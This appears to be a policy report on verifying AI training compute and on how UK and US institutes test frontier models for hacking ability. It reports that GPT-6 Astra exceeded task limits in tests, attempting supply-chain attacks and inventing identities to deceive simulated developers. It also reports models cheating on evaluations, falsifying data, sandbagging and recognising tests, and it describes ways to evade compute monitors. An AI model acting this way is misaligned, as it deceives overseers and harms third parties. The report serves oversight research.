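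**Network monitoring.** A company that secretly trains a model will usually want to move the weights, or at least the model's answers, out of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on the data centre's external connection and hash all the traffic. An inspector could later pick hashes at random and ask the company to produce and explain the data behind them. By the sampling formula, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a company that misreported 0.1 per cent of its traffic. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the device sends, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

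Nobody has built the device yet, though its designers think a small team could do so in a few months. Its main weakness is that the rounding differences that complicate re-execution also force an inspector to accept small variations in a model's answers. A company could use those variations to smuggle out information. The designers estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). In a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity for customers, this would add up to 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. The device also would not reveal a hidden model that the company used only inside the building.

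Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips instead. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow link to the outside could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. But developers keep finding ways to train over slower connections.

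**Workload classification.** Training loads a chip differently from inference. In inference, a chip passes data forwards through the model. In training, it also works backwards through the model to calculate corrections, then updates the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that recognises training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Over more than 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, it was right 98.2 per cent of the time and mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. At that rate, one reading from each of 100,000 chips only serving customers would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest workloads, including training that the researchers had disguised.

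These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so they are useful only if the chip's hardware prevents the operator from substituting false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The operator's software cannot falsify the probe's readings, but the operator has to let someone install the probe, and inspectors would probably have to guard it continuously.

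Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to fool their own detector. Their disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, which would discourage a company in a hurry. The most effective one hid brief updates to a small part of the model among long stretches of inference. A detector trained on the other disguises caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The researchers wrote that rule for this disguise, so the lower figures are a better guide to how the detector would perform against an unforeseen one.

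Both experiments used only Nvidia chips, so they are weak evidence about data centres that run on Huawei's. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) covers the harder case where an inspector trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. It looks to delays and memory behaviour for signs that the chip is being used.

**Tamper-resistant chips.** Chips could also keep their own records. In Shavit's design, firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, would save a hash of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and ask the company to match each hash to a declared run. Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year for a company with 100,000 chips, and about 6,000 a year for a stockpile of 10 million, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run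 of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors can sample only chips they know of, so the design also depends on a register of who owns each one.

A determined state could tamper with the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys designs that would add a guard processor beside the AI chip. The guard would count operations and hash the training data, and it would erase its secret keys if anyone broke into the casing. Companies have already bought very large numbers of chips without such protection. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

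Staff may know about a hidden site that no sensor covers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the easiest verification layers to start with, because they need little new technology. But they call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many employees know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Scher and Thiergart describe both methods as likely to be effective. Their view is most plausible for a large run, which needs many engineers. However, a company could confine the secret to a small team or tell most of its staff that the project was legitimate.

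### Later training and generated data

Even a complete and truthful record does not settle which operations count toward the total. Companies keep training a model after the main run. They may *fine-tune* it on selected examples or use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. Scher and Thiergart focus on the main run and acknowledge that future agreements may also have to cover later training and inference.

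A company could declare later training as a chain, in which each stage starts from the weights the company committed to at the end of the previous stage. Fine-tuning would fit this scheme easily. Reinforcement learning is harder to fit because the model generates much of its own data during training, and Shavit notes that the company cannot commit to such data in advance. The company would have to hash the data as they appeared. Reinforcement learning also mixes long stretches of inference with short updates, which can make it look a lot like Gargiulo and Kulp's best disguise, so a classifier that flagged the disguise might also flag ordinary research.

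Distillation is another problem, because much of the computation takes place outside the run that the company declares. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the backward pass in training takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training a model on a token takes about three times as many operations as running the token through it. Suppose a company trains a small model on text from a model ten times its size. Generating each token with the large model takes 10 units of computation, and training the small model on it takes 3. A declaration that covered only the small model's training run would include 3 of the 13 units, or 23 per cent. The share would be lower still if the company also generated text that it threw away.

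If the large model belongs to another company, the 10 units appear in that company's data centre, probably as ordinary customer traffic. Each company could reasonably leave them out of its total. If both included them, a government that added the two totals would count them twice. An inspector could examine the committed training data in the secure facility, but might not be able to tell reliably from the text which model wrote it.

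Counters on the chips would record all of a company's own computation, including failed experiments and the steps that Open-1B's developers repeated after restarts, but would not show which model the work had benefited. Laws that set compute thresholds have to define which work counts, and a government that passes on a figure for training compute should state which stages it includes.

### How close the methods are to use

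Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually build all six layers. They expected the layers that rely on chips, network taps and sensors to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure progressed substantially. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. MIRI, the two researchers' institute, again warned in its March 2026 *Summary* of their work that measurements such as power draw are hard to protect against deliberate cheating. MIRI's caution is more persuasive because it has little reason to play down what verification can do. It believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless governments intervene, and it wants an international agreement.

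Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, draws on a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and is somewhat more optimistic about starting now. He points to *confidential computing*, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden while a program runs and lets outsiders confirm which program it was. Anthropic, the non-profit OpenMined and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have demonstrated techniques of this kind by running code they had all inspected on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data. Harack thinks this is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets, but he would not rely on it against American or Chinese state hackers. Protecting state secrets would take a neutral, jointly supervised data centre and, he estimates, a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking.

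Prototypes have advanced during 2026. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, published in April, describes promising ways to verify training but finds that none yet exists at the scale of frontier runs. Open-1B has since made exact re-execution possible for a small model. Amodo reports that it is combining network taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also reports that the start-up Lucid Computing has set up servers for a government-funded team to attack, and that the team will publish both its failures and its successes. Amodo builds these systems itself, and its account gives no error rates or costs.

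Companies could start committing to their records before the rest of the verification system is ready. Shavit suggested in 2023 that they publish hashed transcripts of their large runs. If a company hashes the records of a run now and keeps the files, an inspector with a suitable facility could check them years later. Nobody can be sure a company hasn't rewritten its records if it waits to hash them until someone asks.

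## Testing what a model can do

Even a perfect record of a training run would not show whether the finished model can break into a power grid. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run models to answer such questions and publish the results. They need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, but they can download and test an open-weight model without permission.

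### How a government runs a test

Testers start from a threat, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and look for tasks that represent it and can be scored. In a *capture-the-flag* task, for example, the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI has 96 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest suit a specialist with more than ten years' experience, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

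Each of these tasks tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the model has to work through from an initial foothold. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

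The testers then choose which version of the model to test. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block misuse. A test with these safeguards on measures roughly what an ordinary customer can get out of the model, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or found a way round the safeguards. The choice can change a score considerably. On a test of troubleshooting biology experiments, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a score of 48 per cent, or 63 per cent after adjusting for questions the model refused.

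When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its cyber ranges, it switched off the model's classifiers. According to OpenAI, AISI also allowed live internet access so that the model could download tools, as a human attacker would. Under these more realistic conditions, some of the AI agents in the tests acted against real people and organisations outside the range. AISI has since changed the security of its testing environment.

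How hard the testers try also affects the result. They give the model an *agent scaffold*, a program that lets it run commands and keep working towards a goal. They also decide how many attempts it gets and how many tokens it can use on each. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one run of The Last Ones. A run that uses all of them costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so a hostile state could afford thousands of runs.

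The simplest score is the number of flags a model retrieves or steps it completes. AISI also calculates a *time horizon*. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, so the human times are uncertain too.

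Finally, the testers publish a report, which is useful to another government only if it includes these choices. "The model failed our hacking test" could mean that the model refused to begin or that it ran out of tokens one step before finishing.

### Results on The Last Ones

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Washington and Beijing, on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the 32-step range The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It also solved 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network,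 so the test gave little evidence of its ability to attack the industrial part.

By May, AISI had received a newer version. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

With only ten attempts, a model that finishes 3 could have a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, and one that finishes 6 could have a rate between about 26 and 88 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. The results on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because no model had finished it before.

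AISI wrote that Mythos Preview could "at least" attack small, weakly defended company networks where someone had already gained access. The test range had no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A government that quoted the 3 of 10 result without these conditions would be vouching for more than its own institute had found.

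### Why a failed test proves little

A test can show that a model can do at least certain things, but it can never show that the model can do no more, because a more skilful tester might succeed where another failed.

A model can fail a test by chance even if it has the ability being tested. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing an attack each time it tries. If testers give it ten attempts, it will fail all of them about 60 per cent of the time, and they may report that it never succeeded. Even a model with a 25 per cent chance per attempt would fail all ten in about one test in 18. An attacker who can use the first model 100 times will almost certainly succeed at least once, because the chance of 100 failures is only 0.6 per cent.

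A model can also succeed at tasks it previously failed when it is allowed more tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite but failed the sixth at least some of the time. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

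A model may also be able to do more after the test than it could during it, because someone may write a better scaffold or fine-tune it, or the company may release a new version under the same name. The model might also do worse on the test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it.

An honest statement about a dangerous ability would be something like "our institute gave the model 50 attempts of 100 million tokens each, with its safeguards off, and it never completed the attack". This is less reassuring than "the model cannot do this", but a rival's experts could judge how strong the evidence is.

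A declaration about "the most capable model in our country" would also need frequent updates. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the best model would handle tasks about six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have both since beaten that trend.

### OpenAI's claims and AISI's findings on Astra

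OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and classified it as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, but offered no ideas of their own. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. It also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

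Irregular, a private security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found somewhat less capability than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's browser and operating-system results, because the company has withheld the products' names while their makers fix the flaws. Still, the "Critical" label obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards even for use inside the company, so it had some reason not to overstate the danger.

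OpenAI also claimed that Astra was better behaved than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. To test this, it replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, and had each model carry out the final stage in a simulated workspace. A monitoring system flagged seriously unwanted behaviour, such as using a password without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

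AISI also tested Astra's behavior in a harsher setting. It gave the model a very difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so Astra could do no real harm. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would attack targets outside the challenge, especially through a *supply-chain attack*, which plants malicious code in software that other people use.

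Astra took such out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. It sometimes invented identities to deceive the simulated developers, or first made useful contributions to their project to win their trust. When the instructions forbade internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs. In a sample of the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra's written reasoning always mentioned the limits of its task, but Astra often exceeded them.

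These figures come from OpenAI's own document, which includes a summary of AISI's findings. AISI published a separate account on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, and reported that Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI's and AISI's findings can both be true, because most of OpenAI's tasks were ordinary office programming, while AISI designed its challenge to tempt the model into breaking the rules. A government that shared only OpenAI's comparison would accurately describe average behaviour. But a rival worried about an agent attacking its networks during a test would learn much more from AISI's result. It would also want to know that one clearer instruction cut the rate by a factor of 30.

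### Cheating, easy tests and suspicious models

In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model can reach the right answer by a route the testers did not intend. OpenAI found a simple example in a biology test that asked models which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. The testers had not told the models how many were right, but some early versions of Astra inferred the number from a setting whose name included "single_true".

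Testers have to decide how to count runs in which a model cheats, and the decision can determine the result. METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, depending on how it treated cheating: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. In a hacking test, the right treatment is not obvious, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking skill. A government that reported only one of METR's three values would hide a more than twentyfold uncertainty.

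Evaluators are also running out of tests difficult enough for the best models. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. AISI's longest narrow cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and the newer Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without the limit, AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for the latest models. When a model solves every task, its score gives only a minimum for its ability and cannot distinguish it from a model ten times as capable.

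A model can also get a perfect score partly from memory. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asks for a working attack on each. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because the model had seen old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to break in. OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

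Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned this possibility in 41 per cent of runs at one of its highest effort settings and 51 per cent at the maximum. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often suspected it was being tested.

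A model that suspects it is in a simulation could also behave worse. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew the environment was simulated, the test is weak evidence of what it would do on a live network. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then exceeded their limits. AISI was running further experiments to find out how much this belief affects Astra's behaviour.

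Hiding the signs of a test from a model is difficult. AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its research platform and tried to remove the clues. In April 2026 it reported that the agent had still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

A government also has to know that the model it tested is the one people use. Apollo examined a near-final version of Astra, and AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed substantially between two versions of the same model. If an institute sends its questions to a company's servers, it cannot see which weights produced the answers. The company could commit to a hash of the finished weights, as in the schemes for checking training, and inspectors could compare it with a hash of the weights on the company's servers. Even if the hashes match, customers may use the model with safeguards and tools that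 differ from those in the test.

### Open-weight models from China

Several of these problems do not arise with open-weight models. CAISI can run a Chinese open-weight model without the company's permission or a declaration from Beijing. It knows exactly which file it tested, and anyone else can test the same one.

When DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran it on rented Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results. It then gave V4 Pro and several American models the same tests in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro roughly level with American models released two months earlier, including Opus 4.6. CAISI found it closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

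| Test | Tasks kept from developers? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | No | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | No | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Yes | 60% | 44% |

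V4 Pro kept up with Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics but fell well behind on the two tests that CAISI considers free from contamination. This may be because DeepSeek trained the model on material resembling the public tests. But V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking tasks, which came from a public platform, so it may instead be weaker at long practical work.

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability *a* and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *d*. The chance that the model solves the task is

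1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

CAISI finds the values for each model's ability and each task's difficulty that best fit all the results, then converts each ability to a score. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have kept only the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But it also chose to give each of the five fields equal weight, so its one hacking test counted as much as its three mathematics tests together. DeepSeek could reasonably object that this favours American strengths, just as CAISI could object if DeepSeek picked its own tests. Chinese experts cannot fully settle the argument by repeating the work, because CAISI has not published PortBench, one of the tests. If it did, developers could train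 their models on it, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of ability.

CAISI also belongs to a government with a stake in the results. In September 2025 it compared three earlier DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the DeepSeek models behind in performance, cost and security. In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Officials in Beijing would have reason to consider that statement when judging the findings. But CAISI's results do not always favour American companies. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test by 93.1 to 91.8 per cent but trailed on a hacking test by 50.5 to 65.6.

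AISI separately measured the gap in hacking ability and found it smaller than CAISI's eight months. In 2026 the leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two results do not conflict, because CAISI covered five fields and compared DeepSeek with a different set of models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it did not adapt its methods to get the best out of them. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the tests. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

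The two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts. On ExploitBench, it took full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

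The institutes called these results preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and its hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They based Kimi K3's overall score on ExploitBench alone, which the American models may have partly memorized. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but it does not show which model is more dangerous in public use. The publicly available American models have their safeguards on, while a criminal can use an open-weight model as it is.

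Testing published models also misses any model a company keeps private. If Moonshot or DeepSeek had a stronger model for its own use, or for the Chinese government, neither institute would have the weights to test.

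## How government testing institutes get access to models

No federal law requires American developers to show unreleased models to CAISI or AISI, so both institutes rely on arrangements that developers can decline. What either government could vouch for depends on the terms and duration of those arrangements.

### What the companies have agreed to

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating the first two agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Meta was not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described them as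 every major American lab.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the main official description of the terms of CAISI's agreements with developers. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release and do other research with the developers, who "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Experts from elsewhere in government can take part through a task force called TRAINS. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its members come from agencies including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA).

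By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the models or give the results in its announcement, so a foreign government could learn from it how often CAISI tests but not what it found.

In the simplest form of access, the company gives testers an account, perhaps with the safeguards switched off, and they send requests to its servers without seeing which weights produce the answers. Alternatively, the company could install a copy of the weights on a government-controlled machine. Testers could then compute a hash of the file, fine-tune the model to see how easily someone could undo its safety training, and examine its internal calculations for signs of sandbagging. This would be much riskier for the company, because a leak from that machine could give away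 its most valuable property.

Classified testing would normally require running the model on computers approved for secret material, so the developer might have to deliver the weights. The announcement does not mention weights or say whose computers CAISI uses.

AISI's arrangements are voluntary too. Since the UK set up the institute in 2023, leading companies have let it test models before release, and some have given it a good deal of access. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers and received two successive versions of Mythos Preview. But the companies have made no binding promise to provide the same access to their next models.

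### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route to the companies' models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Officials must build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

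A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose them together. The order gives no agency the power to require a licence or prior approval for releasing a model.

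The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer two and still comply with the order's wording. Trump abandoned an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order's tests cover only hacking, so a company could take part fully without its model being tested under it for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI does test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements.

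The developer also has to initiate testing. The NSA cannot test an unreleased closed model that nobody has given it, so a company that does not submit its model will probably avoid the designation, however capable the model is.

Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said it would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

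Only participating companies would receive details of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios also reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the UK did not respond.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

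There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, since developers could train their models on leaked tasks and attackers could learn from them. But the White House withheld much more. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not know the criteria, the trusted partners or the companies involved. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start in the AI race.

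In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already do secret work and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Involving the centres would take more time and money, but it would give the government a second opinion without publishing the tests.

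A second opinion would also be useful abroad. If Washington told Beijing that a model had been through its review, neither Chinese officials nor most of America's allies would know how hard the tests were or what score counted as dangerous.

| What a tester would want | CAISI's agreements, as NIST describes them | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| The model before release | Yes, with no stated period | Yes, for up to 30 days |
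| A version with reduced safeguards | "Frequently" provided | Not mentioned |
| The weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Models meant only for internal use | CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but NIST mentions no general right | Developers may submit models under development |
| Freedom to publish the results | Not mentioned | Access is subject to nondisclosure terms; officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

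The missing training data would matter even if a tester had a perfect copy of the model. CAISI suspected that public tests overstated DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities, and the training data could have helped show whether they did. Internal models are a larger gap. Both routes focus on release, but a company can use a powerful model in its own research for months without releasing it, and that model could break out of a test just as a public one could.

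### Who decides what the institutes publish

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented it. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. The Journal linked the decision to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also thought the order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group.

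The White House did not confirm the instruction. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, responded to the news reports by writing to Cairncross on 26 June. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and argued that CAISI's public reports had shown businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

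If officials did impose a pause, it did not stop CAISI and AISI from testing Kimi K3 in July and then publishing a joint assessment. Officials may have lifted the pause by then, or they may have made an exception for Chinese models. A rival would want to know which, because an institute that could publish only the weaknesses of foreign models would give a misleading picture even if each report were accurate.

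Britain's AISI has published detailed findings about American models, including Mythos Preview and Astra. Any limit on CAISI therefore makes AISI more important to everyone outside the US government, as long as AISI can get access to the models.

### The models withheld from Britain

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays the report, which traced the request to Cairncross's office. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

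A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" and that the companies were American. The aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because whoever first gets a model that can find unknown software flaws has a head start in fixing them. A British official would want the model just as early for the same reason.

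Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. The company's announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said Anthropic was working with the government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted two occasions in a month when Anthropic did not give AISI a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access.

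The consequences differed by model. Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna were already out when the request became public, so AISI could presumably test them as an ordinary customer, with their safeguards on and without any early warning. For a few weeks, it could not test Mythos 5.1 even as a customer. It therefore had less access to the latest Mythos, from Britain's closest ally, than to DeepSeek's Chinese open-weight models, which it could download.

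The companies probably could not have refused comfortably. The order gives the White House no power to stop a developer from sharing a model, and the administration presented its message as a request. But Anthropic had strong reasons to go along with it. Bloomberg reported that the government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national earlier in the year. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May.

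AISI could still work on models it already had, and it published its findings on Astra on 28 September. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). A week later the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report did not mention whether AISI had since received Mythos 5.1 or whether Clayton's group had made the decision.

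Seventeen days passed between the two newspaper reports. A gap that short does limited harm to a testing programme, but a year would be much more serious because the best models' hacking ability has been growing quickly. During such a gap, a British statement to a third country about the latest American models would have to rest on whatever AISI had last been able to test.

### Money, staff and secure facilities

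Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Its funding allows work such as its cyber ranges. CAISI sits inside NIST and had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Lawmakers had drafted bills to grant it that standing, but none had passed. A future Commerce Secretary could reshape it as easily as Howard Lutnick did in June 2025, when he renamed it and changed its mission.

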